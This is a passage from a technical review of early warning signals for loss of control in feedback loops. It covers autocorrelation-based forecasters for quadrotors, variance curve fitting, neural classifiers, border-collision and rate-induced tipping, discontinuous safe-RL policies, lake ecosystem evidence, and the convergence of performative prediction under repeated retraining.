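A simulation lets the experimenter set how far the loop is from instability, which nobody knows exactly on a real quadrotor. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), the preprint of the propeller study, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring, controlled through a slow actuator. The loop becomes unstable when the controller's gain exceeds 4.59. As they raised the gain from 0.5 to 3, AC1 rose and the disk margin shrank. The disk margin is a standard measure of how much gain and phase error a loop can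 tolerate. AC1 can be computed from the recorded motion alone, without the linear model that the disk margin requires.

The simulated pendulum on a cart from the first section is a harder test because it is nonlinear. Van Beers and colleagues measured AC1 in the actuator's force on the cart, using windows of 32 samples.

| Change to the plant | Setting | Median AC1 | Runs in which the pendulum fell |
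|---|---|---|---|
| Toppling torque multiplied by d | d = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0 of 100 |
| | d = 1 | 0.74 | 0 of 100 |
| | d = 2 | 0.79 | 0 of 100 |
| | d = 2.5 | 0.83 | 0 of 100 |
| | d = 3 | – | 98 of 100 |
| Lighter cart | 2 kg | 0.71 | 0 of 100 |
| | 1 kg | 0.75 | 0 of 100 |
| | 0.2 kg | 0.79 | 1 of 100 |
| | 0.1 kg | – | 100 of 100 |

AC1 showed signs of trouble before the controller's performance did. Between d = 0.5 and d = 2, AC1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79, while the average angular error hardly changed. The pendulum's balance did not get noticeably worse until d = 2.5.

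But no single value of AC1 marks the danger point. AC1 was 0.79 in a loop that could still withstand a 25% increase in toppling torque, and also in one where halving the cart's mass made every run fail. AC1 did not come close to 1 in either series before the pendulum began to fall.

The baseline AC1 was 0.74 in one series and 0.71 in the other, even though the settings d = 1 and a 2 kg cart describe the same plant with the same controller. The listed difference is the starting position, which was 10 centimeters off target in the first series. The 0.03 gap in AC1 is more than half the increase between d = 1 and d = 2, so an engineer has to record the healthy baseline under the same operating conditions as the later measurements.

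### Can a gentle test reveal a dangerous weakness?

It would be useful to check a quadrotor in hover before flying a difficult maneuver. Van Beers and colleagues first tried this in simulation by reducing the thrust of one rotor. The simulated quadrotor could still hover with 90% of that rotor's thrust missing, but with 80% missing it lost control in every attempt at a fast figure eight. Lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) in hover rose with the loss of thrust, so the hovering data already indicated the weakness.

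Real flights only partly supported this. With 21.5% of one rotor's thrust missing, AC1 in hover was clearly above its healthy value. The warning was justified, because the quadrotor crashed in three of five figure-eight flights and repeatedly shot upward in the other two. With 14.6% missing, AC1 showed no apparent change in hover but rose during the figure eight, which the quadrotor completed. Each condition had only five flights.

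Lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1), like the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, describes how the system recovers from small disturbances near its current operating point. A quadrotor can be stable in hover but close to instability in a fast turn, so a normal AC1 reading in hover doesn't show that it will be stable in demanding flight.

The same paper recommends using the controller's output or the actuator's response as the signal, since closed-loop instability is likely to appear there. If F is the sampling rate and normal control activity lies below frequency f, it recommends a moving average of at most F/(4f) samples and an AC1 window at least eight times as long. For the pendulum, F is 100 samples per second and f is 6.25 cycles per second, which gives a 4-sample moving average and a 32-sample AC1 window. Estimates from a 32-sample window are noisy, with a standard error of about 0.12 for a simple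 signal with an AC1 near 0.73. A longer window shows a lasting change more clearly but responds later.

### Forecasting the moment of failure

The propeller study compared groups of flights after they had ended, but a warning system has to work during a flight. Van Beers and colleagues built one for quadrotors and tested it on recordings that included 91 real losses of control. In 83 of these, a deliberate fast spin had set off the growing oscillations described in the first section. The researchers counted control as lost when roll or pitch first passed 90 degrees.

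Their forecaster combines the four rotor speeds into three signals, for roll, pitch and yaw, and computes AC1 for each over a tenth of a second. It compares recent AC1 values with two reference distributions, one from healthy flight and one from loss of control, and calculates the probability that the quadrotor is losing control from how closely the values match each distribution. It raises an alarm when this probability, averaged over the three signals, passes about 0.88.

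The method estimates the time left before loss of control by running several copies of this detector over time windows of different lengths. Suppose one window covers 300 samples and another covers 750. As the quadrotor becomes unstable, abnormal values fill the short window first. If the trend continues, the long window should fill 450 samples later, which is 0.9 seconds at 500 samples a second. The researchers chose the longest window so that its alarm roughly coincides with the loss of control, so an alarm from a shorter window gives an estimate of the time left. The method uses a third window, of intermediate length, to check whether the approach to instability is speeding up.

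On a 265-gram quadrotor, the forecaster detected all 34 losses of control before they happened. On average, the alarm came before roll or pitch passed 40 degrees, and this quadrotor routinely exceeded 70 degrees in normal flight. On a 56-gram quadrotor, the forecaster detected 48 of 49 losses of control, but two of those 48 detections gave no advance warning. In the remaining flight, the alarm went off before the spin began.

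For the smaller quadrotor, the researchers compared the forecaster with recurrent networks that Altena, van Beers and de Visser had trained in 2023 on data from the same aircraft. They used the best training run of each type.

| Forecaster | Losses of control detected, out of 49 | Alarms before the spin began, out of 49 | False alarms in normal flights, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 forecaster | 48 | 1 | 1 |
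| CNN-LSTM network | 43 | 6 | 4 |
| LSTM network | 41 | 8 | 6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM network | 40 | 9 | 2 |
| GRU network | 17 | 32 | 2 |

The networks never missed a loss of control, but they often gave false alarms, one of them in all six normal flights. The AC1 forecaster was more selective but gave a shorter warning, about 0.44 seconds on average. Its timing errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, so a single forecast is not a reliable estimate of the time left. Van Beers and colleagues consider the warning long enough for a controller that acts 4,000 times a second, but they did not test whether a controller could use it to recover.

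The forecaster also works without any recordings of failures. For the 265-gram quadrotor, the researchers replaced the measured distribution of AC1 at loss of control with the assumption that it lies anywhere between 0.9 and 1. The numbers of detections and false alarms did not change, but the warnings came slightly later. This is an advantage over the networks, which needed data from 49 failures.

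### Other aircraft and false alarms

A detector tuned on deliberate spins might recognize only spinning. To test this, van Beers and colleagues applied the detector tuned on the 265-gram quadrotor to two other quadrotors that had shot upward without such a spin. One flew outdoors and had a frame that resonated with its controller. The other flew indoors in the wind of a fan. The detector caught all eight failures, four on each aircraft, so it responds to more than spinning.

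They describe this as a transfer without retuning. That is true of the alarm threshold and the detector's windows, but they took the healthy baseline from each new aircraft's own flights. For the indoor quadrotor, they also changed the moving average and the AC1 window.

The timing did not transfer. On the outdoor quadrotor, the forecast time of failure was wrong by 3.1 seconds on average, several times longer than the forecaster's warnings. On the indoor one, the average error was 0.7 seconds. The forecaster converts window lengths into seconds, so its forecasts depend on how fast the particular failure develops, which a designer must know in advance.

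Across the four aircraft, the forecaster raised a false alarm in 5 of 31 normal flights. At least one of these flights was arguably a near miss. It was the outdoor quadrotor's only flight without a failure, and the alarm coincided with rotor-speed oscillations of a kind that often led to failure on that aircraft. A false alarm in about one of every six flights would still be too many if the alarm triggered an emergency landing, but it might be acceptable if the alarm only made the quadrotor slow down.

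### How far away is the threshold?

Except in such short-term forecasts, a rise in AC1 shows only that the loop has become less stable, not how much more stability it can lose before it fails. It also does not identify the cause, so an operator who receives a warning still has to find out whether a propeller, a motor or a software update is responsible. If the baseline comes from a loop that was already close to instability, the loop may fail before AC1 rises noticeably.

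Variance offers a way to estimate the distance, because it grows without limit in a predictable way. In continuous time it is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. In the fold example the rate is 2√p, so the variance grows as 1/√p. Before a Hopf bifurcation it grows as 1/d, where d is the parameter's distance from the threshold. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, fits a curve of this kind to the variance at a series of parameter values:

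V(u) = A(u_c − u)^(−γ) + B

The estimated threshold is u_c, the parameter value at which the fitted curve becomes infinite. The method also fits a straight line and raises an alarm only if the curve fits much better than the line at three successive parameter values, because a linear rise in variance may mean that the noise is getting stronger.

This guards against false alarms from signals that rise steadily when no bifurcation is approaching. Many studies judge a warning signal by how consistently it rises, using a rank correlation whose maximum is 1. In one of Masuda's simulations, the noise grew steadily and there was no bifurcation, yet the rank correlation averaged 0.87, higher than in any of the simulations with a bifurcation. The new method raised no false alarm in 100 runs of that model or in 100 runs of a second model without a bifurcation.

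It detected between 93% and 100% of the approaching transitions, depending on the model. Estimating their thresholds was harder. Masuda counted an estimate as accurate if its error was at most a tenth of the distance between the starting value and the true threshold. By this standard, 91% of the estimates were accurate for a fold in a model of overharvesting, but only 21% for a Hopf bifurcation in a predator–prey model. There, the estimated threshold averaged 2.38, while the true value was 2.6. This weakness matters for controllers because delayed feedback tends to produce Hopf bifurcations.

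The method needs readings at ten or more parameter values before it can give a warning, but the propeller study had only three levels of damage. Masuda tested the method only on simulated data, none of it from a control loop, and notes that there is still little experimental evidence that variance diverges near real tipping points.

### Learned classifiers

AC1 and variance each reduce a recording to one number, but a neural network can look for other patterns in the same data. *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (Bury, Sujith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a well-known version of this approach. The method is to simulate many simple systems approaching a bifurcation, add noise, and train a network to recognize the recordings that lead to a transition. The idea is that very different systems behave alike near the same type of bifurcation, so a network trained on simple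 equations may recognize the pattern in a lake or an engine. In 2023, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues extended the approach to discrete-time bifurcations, which include the flip.

Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, trained a network called EWSNet on simple theoretical models. They report that it reliably predicted real transitions, from rapid climate change to the collapse of animal populations. EWSNet is also meant to distinguish catastrophic transitions from gradual ones, which would be useful to a control engineer because eigenvalues alone cannot make that distinction for a Hopf bifurcation. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2023) applies machine learning to climate transitions. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for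 predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, trained a network to estimate where a transition will occur, even from data recorded at irregular intervals.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a review of warning methods, concludes that such classifiers can warn earlier than critical slowing down. Their estimated probability of a transition sometimes reaches 1 well before the transition. But they remain prone to false alarms, especially on systems unlike those in their training data. This is a serious problem for control loops because the training data usually come from simple equations. A quadrotor's rotor speed data, for example, reflect vibration, filtering and the pilot's commands, which those equations leave out.

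One response is to give the network examples from the system it is monitoring. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) introduces TipPFN, a network trained on many simulated systems that can take example recordings as input without any change to its weights. On 14 test systems from climate science, engineering and biology, some real and others partly simulated, it detected transitions earlier and more accurately than AC1-type indicators and previous networks. It also worked without examples. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts*, in-context learning lets networks trained only on bifurcations detect, with reasonable skill, transitions caused by noise or by a rapidly changing parameter.

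### Neural policies

All the controllers in the Delft experiments were hand-designed. There seems to be no published test of AC1 or variance as a warning signal for a trained neural policy. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) comes closest. It analyzes a simple policy that learns from rewards and penalties, and finds that learning takes longer and longer as the strength of the penalty approaches a critical value. However, it measures how fast the weights converge during training, not how fast a finished control loop recovers from a disturbance.

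In principle, the method should work for a smooth policy that holds a plant at an equilibrium. The derivation uses only the multiplier of the closed loop, so it holds whether a person or a training algorithm chose the controller. In the one-neuron loop with ten readings a second and k = 1.5, AC1 is −0.5. If a busy processor slows the controller to eight readings a second, k rises to 1.875 and AC1 falls to −0.875. The loop is still stable and its weights are unchanged, but the drop in AC1 shows that most of the stability margin is gone.

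Walking policies would need a different procedure, because their healthy motion is a cycle. Recording the state at the same point in each stride would make a steady gait appear as an equilibrium. AC1 would then measure how much of a disturbance survives from one stride to the next. This would not work for the chaotic gaits that Young and Pugeault found, in which small disturbances grow even when the robot is walking well. A ReLU policy can also lose stability at a border collision, where the multiplier jumps without slowing down beforehand.

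A first test would need only a trained policy and a simulator. The experimenter could add payload in small steps until the loop fails, recording the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) and variance of the policy's actions at each step. Because the simulator provides the Jacobian, the experimenter could compare both measures with the true eigenvalues. Repeating the test with gusts and with a constant payload would show how often the measures rise for reasons other than approaching instability.

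## Which abrupt changes come without warning?

AC1 and variance can warn of an abrupt change only if the loop recovers from disturbances more slowly beforehand. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) found in *Early warning signals* that most ecological research had focused on cases that combine an abrupt shift, a bifurcation and critical slowing down. But they also listed abrupt shifts without slowing down, and slowing down without an abrupt shift.

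A control loop can fail without first taking longer to recover from small disturbances if a disturbance is too large, a parameter changes too fast, the dynamics have a kink, or the task has no continuous solution.

### Noise and large disturbances

The recovery rate describes the loop only near its equilibrium, so it doesn't measure the distance to the edge of the region of attraction. In the fold example, x' = p − x², small disturbances at p = 1 die out quickly, at a rate of 2, but after a single push that lowers x by more than 2, x never returns to the equilibrium. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, call this shock-induced tipping. The data recorded before the push contain no sign that it is coming.

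Ordinary noise can have the same effect when many small kicks happen to add up. Picture the state as a ball in a valley, with the unstable equilibrium at the top of the ridge. The average time before noise carries the ball over the ridge grows exponentially with the ridge's height divided by the noise variance. For the fold example, the standard approximation is

mean time ≈ (π/√p) · exp( 8p^(3/2) / (3σ²) )

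where the noise adds variance σ² per unit of time. The table gives approximate values at p = 1, with ten samples per time unit.

| Noise strength σ | AC1 | Standard deviation of x | Mean time before escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 54 million |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 135,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 5,200 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 730 |

AC1 does not indicate the danger, but variance rises. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes count such a rise as a false alarm because no bifurcation is approaching. An operator might still want the alarm, since stronger noise makes an escape more likely. But variance and AC1 can also change when someone replaces a sensor with one that has a different measurement error.

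A system can recover faster from small disturbances even as noise becomes more likely to push it out of its region of attraction. In the system x' = −x/w + x³/w³, the edges of the region of attraction are at x = −w and x = w, and small disturbances decay at rate 1/w. As w falls from 1 to 0.1, the system recovers ten times as fast, so lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) and variance both fall. But the edges are also ten times closer, so noise of the same strength carries the state over them sooner.

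Warning indicators can also disagree when a control loop is chaotic. In a crisis, a small change in a parameter suddenly alters or destroys a chaotic attractor. Boettiger and colleagues describe a population model in which variance fell as a crisis approached, while lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) rose. A walking policy with a chaotic gait might behave similarly, but there seems to be no published test of this.

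To detect these risks, an engineer has to measure the region of attraction itself. A Lyapunov certificate gives a region from which the loop is guaranteed to return, and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the states from which the worst disturbance leads to failure. Its guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

### Parameters that move too fast

In the first section's example of rate-induced tipping, x' = (x + λ)² − μ, the input λ rises at a steady rate r. At any fixed λ, the loop has a stable equilibrium and recovers at rate 2√μ, so an engineer who tests fixed values of λ will find the loop equally stable at all of them. But once r exceeds μ, the state cannot keep up with the moving equilibrium.

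With μ = 1, a state that starts at the stable equilibrium falls 0.68 behind it at r = 0.9 and then stays that far behind. At r = 1.1, the gap keeps growing, and after 8 time units it reaches 2, the distance between the stable and unstable equilibria. The state returns to the stable equilibrium if λ stops changing before then, but x runs away if λ stops later. λ rises by 8.8 in those 8 time units, whereas an instantaneous jump in λ only has to exceed 2 to make x run away.

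Whether AC1 gives any warning depends on how the drift begins. While the state follows the moving equilibrium, disturbances decay at rate 2√(μ − r), which falls from 2 to 0.63 as r goes from 0 to 0.9. AC1 will therefore rise if the drift speeds up gradually. If a payload suddenly starts to slide at r = 1.1, there is no earlier slowing to measure. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes write that rate-induced tipping produces no slowing down. This is true of the loop at each fixed λ, but it does not hold when the drift accelerates slowly.

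Ashwin and colleagues also derived a rough limit on the safe drift rate. In a linear loop that recovers at rate α, the state trails an equilibrium moving at speed r by a distance of r/α. The loop is safe if this distance is smaller than a "tipping radius" R. Setting R to 2, the distance to the unstable equilibrium, gives a limit of r = 4, four times the true value. The linear estimate is too high because the pull toward the equilibrium weakens as the state falls behind. Getting the true limit requires R = 0.5, which an engineer would not know without solving the nonlinear problem.

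Continuation can find the critical rate exactly by varying r in the moving coordinate y = x + λ, where the critical rate is an ordinary fold. If λ drifts irregularly, reachability analysis can treat it as an extra state variable whose speed lies anywhere within a given range. A large region of attraction at every fixed λ does not rule out rate-induced tipping. Ashwin and colleagues give an example in a system that, at any fixed input, returns to a single attractor from every starting state.

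### Kinks in the dynamics

A smooth loop can't lose its stability without an eigenvalue moving to the boundary, but a loop with a kink can. The one-unit ReLU network from the section on weights follows

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + p for x below 0

x(t+1) = −1.5x(t) + p for x above 0

While p is negative, each step halves a small disturbance, so AC1 stays at 0.5 from p = −1 to p = −0.01, provided the noise is too weak to push the state to the kink. When p becomes positive, the multiplier jumps to −1.5 and the network starts to alternate between two values. *Border Collision Bifurcations in Two Dimensional Piecewise Smooth Maps* develops a separate classification for such events because the eigenvalues do not cross the unit circle smoothly.

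This alternation at least starts small and grows in proportion to p, because its two values are 1.14p apart. *The two-dimensional border-collision normal form with a zero determinant* (2024) notes that in piecewise-linear maps of this kind, every bounded attractor shrinks linearly to a point as the parameter approaches the critical value.

Changing the upper slope from −1.5 to 1.5 makes the outcome much worse. For negative p, the map now has a stable equilibrium at 2p and an unstable one at −2p. The two meet at the kink when p = 0, and for positive p there is no equilibrium. Each step halves a small disturbance at both p = −1 and p = −0.001, but the distance to the unstable equilibrium shrinks from 4 to 0.004. At p = 0.001, a state that starts at 0 passes 1 after 16 steps and keeps growing. *Resonance near Border-Collision Bifurcations in Piecewise-Smooth, Continuous Maps* (2010) calls the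 meeting and disappearance of the two equilibria a border-collision fold. Apart from degenerate cases, the only other possibility is that a single equilibrium crosses the kink, as in the first example.

According to *Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025), researchers have observed border-collision bifurcations in power electronics and in mechanical oscillators with impacts. There seems to be no published case in a trained policy that controls a plant. A large ReLU policy may be less prone to sudden jumps than these examples suggest. If each of a thousand units contributes only a little to the policy's slope, the multiplier will change in many small jumps, and AC1 may still drift toward its limit. The risk is probably greatest where a few units account for most of the response. Smooth policies are also at risk, because a motor creates a kink when it reaches its maximum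 force.

Continuation software could detect an approaching border collision by recording the input to every ReLU unit at the equilibrium. If one of these inputs nears zero, the engineer can calculate the eigenvalues with that unit on and off to predict how the loop will behave beyond the kink. If the plant is also piecewise linear, SCYFI can search for equilibria and cycles on both sides of the kink.

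### Tasks that need a discontinuous policy

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while keeping the controlled system out of forbidden states. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some of these tasks can't be solved by any policy that is a continuous function of the state, and standard neural policies are continuous. The paper uses "bifurcation" to mean a jump in the policy's action as the state varies, whereas in bifurcation theory the word means a change in long-run behavior as a parameter varies.

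Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road and should pass it on whichever side the car starts. As the starting position moves from left to right, a continuous policy's initial steering has to go through every value between left and right, including straight ahead.

A car could still drive straight at first and swerve later, so this alone is not a proof. The proof uses a closed curve:

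1. Follow the path of a car that passes on the left, cross the goal area, go back along the path of a car that passes on the right, and return along the line of starting positions. This curve surrounds the obstacle.
2. Let every point on the curve move forward as a car under the policy would. Because the policy and the car's dynamics are continuous, the curve stretches and bends but never breaks.
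3. If every car reaches the goal in time, the whole curve ends up in the goal area. There is no obstacle there, so the curve can shrink to a point.
4. A curve around an obstacle can't shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. At least one car must therefore hit it.

(The full proof adds time as a coordinate, which turns the obstacle into a cylinder.)

A continuous policy can avoid the problem by sending every car around the same side, although it earns less reward. This approach is impossible if the starting positions surround the obstacle, and Zou and colleagues conclude that a continuous policy will then violate the safety constraint for some starting states. However, their theorem assumes that every car reaches the goal within a fixed time. Without that requirement, a continuous policy could stay safe by letting some cars stop in front of the obstacle and arrive late or never.

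Random testing can easily miss the collisions. Suppose the obstacle extends 1 meter to either side of the center line, and the policy steers the car away from the center at 1 meter per second for each meter of offset. Any offset then grows a hundredfold in 4.6 seconds. A car that takes that long to reach the obstacle collides only if it starts within 1 centimeter of the center. On a road 4 meters wide, a random start has a 1 in 200 chance of falling in this band, so 100 random tests have a 61% chance of finding no collisions.

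In Zou and colleagues' simulations, a continuous policy and their discontinuous one earned similarly high rewards, and both seemed safe from random starting positions. They differed when the researchers compared starts at the center with starts 1 centimeter to either side. The researchers then drove a real mobile robot toward a square obstacle at 0.3 meters per second. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the center, whereas with the discontinuous policy it avoided the obstacle from every starting position.

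The discontinuous policy proposes several actions, assigns each a probability, and takes the most probable one, so its action jumps when a different proposal becomes the most probable. Sensor noise near the switching point could make the policy alternate between left and right.

AC1 cannot reveal this kind of failure because nothing about the loop changes over time. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can find the band of dangerous starting states if its grid is fine enough. Forward reachability would return "unknown" for every starting set that overlaps the band, however finely the engineer divides the road. Those results would show the engineer where to look. An evolutionary search for bad trajectories takes less computation, but it can miss a band this narrow.

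### Cascades and hidden slowing down

A loop may depend on another system that has its own threshold. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a slow upstream system that drives a downstream system that changes about 20 times as fast. Each system jumps from a lower stable state to an upper one when its input exceeds 2. A slowly rising external input pushes the upstream system over its threshold, and the upstream system's jump may or may not push the downstream system over too.

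In the hardest case, the upstream state x affects the downstream system only while x is between 0 and 1. It starts near −1.7, loses its lower equilibrium near −1, and ends above 2, so it is in that range only in the middle of its jump. Until then, the downstream system's recovery rate is the same whether or not the system is about to tip. Forecasts from the downstream data were no better than chance until the upstream jump was under way. The useful warning time is therefore only as long as the upstream jump, rather than the slow external change. When x affected the downstream system from the beginning, forecasts were somewhat better than chance.

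A robot could face this problem if its cooling system failed abruptly and one of its motors then overheated. The motor's signals would look normal until the cooling failed. An engineer can address this by also monitoring the upstream system, and can use continuation to work out which upstream outputs, such as motor temperatures, would destabilize the loop.

A slower part of the same system can also mask slowing down. In another of their examples, one recovery rate stays near 2.8 while a second starts higher and falls to zero at a fold. AC1 mainly reflects the slowest recovery, so it shows almost no trend until the second rate drops below the first, shortly before the system tips. A control loop with a slow filter could behave the same way. If a model is available, computing all the eigenvalues reveals the falling rate much earlier.

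Whether a warning appears can also depend on which variable is measured and where the noise acts. Boettiger and colleagues describe a population model with juveniles, adults and predators that approaches a fold bifurcation. Lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) and variance rose only in the number of juveniles, and only when the noise acted on the juveniles alone.

### Missed and false alarms in lakes

Much of the field evidence on warning signals comes from lakes. *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) examined five freshwater ecosystems that had changed abruptly for reasons ecologists understood well. It tested four indicators, including lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) and standard deviation, on each of 16 time series recorded before the changes. The indicators failed in 28 of the 64 cases (44%).

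At least one indicator gave a warning in 14 of the 16 series, in some cases years ahead. Chance could explain this, because if each of the four indicators had an independent 50% chance of giving a warning, at least one would do so in 15 of 16 series on average. AC1 and standard deviation rose together in only five series. Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with trends in simulated data that had no approaching transition. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of these comparisons.

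Every ecosystem in that study had changed, so it could not measure how often the indicators give false alarms. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 time series that led to a critical transition and 242 that did not. The best approach, which combined several time series, had a 59% probability of classifying monthly data correctly and a 71% probability for yearly data, with wide uncertainty. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers had chosen the data processing that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

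They also tested EWSNet, the network that Deb and colleagues had trained on simple models. Its results on monthly data depended heavily on whether the training data had been scaled.

| Version of EWSNet | Correct when a transition followed | Correct when none followed |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled training data | 92% | 20% |
| Scaled training data | 12% | 77% |

The unscaled version detected nearly every transition, but it also raised an alarm in 80% of the series without one. With 44 transitions among 286 series, about 17% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for series picked at random. The network might do better if tuned to each lake, which its developers recommend but O'Brien and colleagues did not do.

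Many of the lakes' abrupt changes were also not the kind these indicators are meant to detect. O'Brien and colleagues examined each lake's plant and animal plankton separately, and only four of the 18 records fitted the pattern of a critical transition. Short records are another cause of missed alarms. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer point out in *No warning for slow transitions* that a record must be long enough to capture the system's response, so slow systems need longer records.

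An indicator can correctly measure a loss of stability and still cause a false alarm if the input approaches the threshold but turns back before reaching it. Ashwin and colleagues simulated an input that rose and then fell, peaking either below or above the threshold. Recovery slowed in both cases, and forecasts that extended the trend were much less reliable than they were for an input that only rose.

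*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the transition was complete. The researchers knew which transition to expect and could compare the lake with an undisturbed one nearby. A control engineer can often arrange similar conditions by pushing one machine toward instability while an identical one runs normally.

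## What happens when a deployed model changes its own inputs?

In the feedback loops discussed so far, a policy acts on a machine and measures the result. A deployed prediction model can also be part of a feedback loop, because people respond to its predictions and their responses become its next training data. A language model is in one whenever its input includes its own earlier output. The state of such a loop is a model or a text instead of a position and a velocity, but we can still ask whether it settles, cycles or diverges.

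### Retraining as a loop

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Practitioners usually respond to the resulting shift in the data by retraining the model, which shifts the data again.

Suppose the model is a single number s, its prediction of an average. The average would be m if nobody reacted to the prediction, and a prediction of s changes it by e·s. Each retraining sets the next prediction to the average observed under the last one:

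s(t+1) = m + e·s(t)

The equilibrium is m/(1 − e) and the multiplier is e, so retraining converges if e lies between −1 and 1. Each loop in the table starts at 10, with m = 10.

| e | Successive predictions | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.4 | settles at 20, which is 2m |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.9 | settles at 6.7 |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9 | swings ever more widely around 4.5 |
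| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | grows without limit |

When e is negative, people act against the prediction, as drivers do when they avoid a road that is forecast to be congested. The loop then loses stability through a flip at e = −1. This equation doesn't limit the swings, but real responses saturate, so the swings would probably stop growing and settle into an alternation, as they do in the one-neuron loop.

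### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result for models with many parameters. It uses three constants:

- ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by d, the data distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
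- β limits how abruptly the loss can change. If the parameters or a data point move by some distance, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times that distance.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A positive γ means that the loss curves upward everywhere, so it has a single minimum.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged. When the model changes by d, the data move by at most εd, so the slope of the loss changes by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is below 1 when ε < γ/β, so all starting models converge to the same one.

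In the example with a single number and squared error, β and γ both equal 2 and ε = |e|, so the theorem gives the exact threshold. It does not distinguish e = 1.2 from e = −1.2, although the remedies differ. With e = −1.2, the engineer can stabilize the loop by moving the prediction only a fraction η of the way to the newly observed average at each retraining. The multiplier becomes 1 − η(1 − e), which is −0.1 for η = 0.5, and the loop converges quickly. With e = 1.2, the multiplier exceeds 1 for every positive η, so slower retraining only delays the divergence.

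Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining may not converge if any one of the three conditions is violated. Their simplest example has no stable model. Suppose inspectors repair a machine whenever its predicted probability of failure is at least one half. A prediction of 1 leads to a repair and no failure, so retraining lowers the prediction to 0. The inspectors then make no repair, the machine fails, and retraining raises the prediction to 1 again. No finite ε bounds this response, because an arbitrarily small change in the prediction can reverse the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, since decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

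### A credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records of 18,357 people, with a model that predicts default from ten features. They simulated applicants' reactions to the model by having each applicant adjust three features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower the predicted risk. The constant ε set how far applicants moved these features. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and failed to converge for large ε. In a version with two features, the model oscillated.

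The theorem guarantees convergence when ε is below a limit, but a model can also converge above it. When the researchers replaced full retraining with single gradient steps, the model still converged for small ε, even though every value they tried exceeded the limit for this method.

### A stable model is not always a good one

Performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that results from deploying it. Retraining doesn't minimize it, because each round treats the current data as fixed. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a more extreme prediction makes the outcome less random and so easier to predict. Retraining doesn't account for this benefit, so it doesn't reach the best model.

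*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β. If ε is also above γ/(2β), retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, and an engineer who checks only for convergence would not notice the problem.

The world can also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to this case and analyzes when retraining can keep up. If m rises by a fixed amount each round in the single-number example, the prediction trails its moving equilibrium by 1/(1 − e) rounds, which is two rounds for e = 0.5 and ten for e = 0.9. A strong self-fulfilling effect therefore makes the model slow to follow outside changes well before it makes retraining unstable.

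### Several learners and one population

Several companies often predict the same outcome and all influence it, as hedge funds do when they trade on price forecasts. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that such a system can pass from stability to chaos. In their model, each learner predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Learner i's prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to the learner's influence λᵢ. After each round, every learner adjusts its weights at learning rate η to reduce its squared error.

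The collective influence L, the sum of all the λᵢ, drives the transition. Piliouras and Yu proved under mild technical conditions that, for fixed influences, sufficiently small learning rates lead to a stable and optimal model. They also proved that, for a fixed learning rate, chaos appears once L is large enough. This second theorem covers learners with two features and a common learning rate, provided the features are not too strongly correlated.

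If all the learners start with the same weights, one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all:

p(t+1) = p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(u(p − v)))

On the right-hand side, p is the current weight, v is the equilibrium and u measures how strongly the learners react. The multiplier at the equilibrium is 1 − u·v(1 − v). In the paper's simulated example, v = 0.7 and u = 20η(1 + L), so the multiplier becomes 1 − 4.2η(1 + L) and the flip occurs when η(1 + L) reaches about 0.476.

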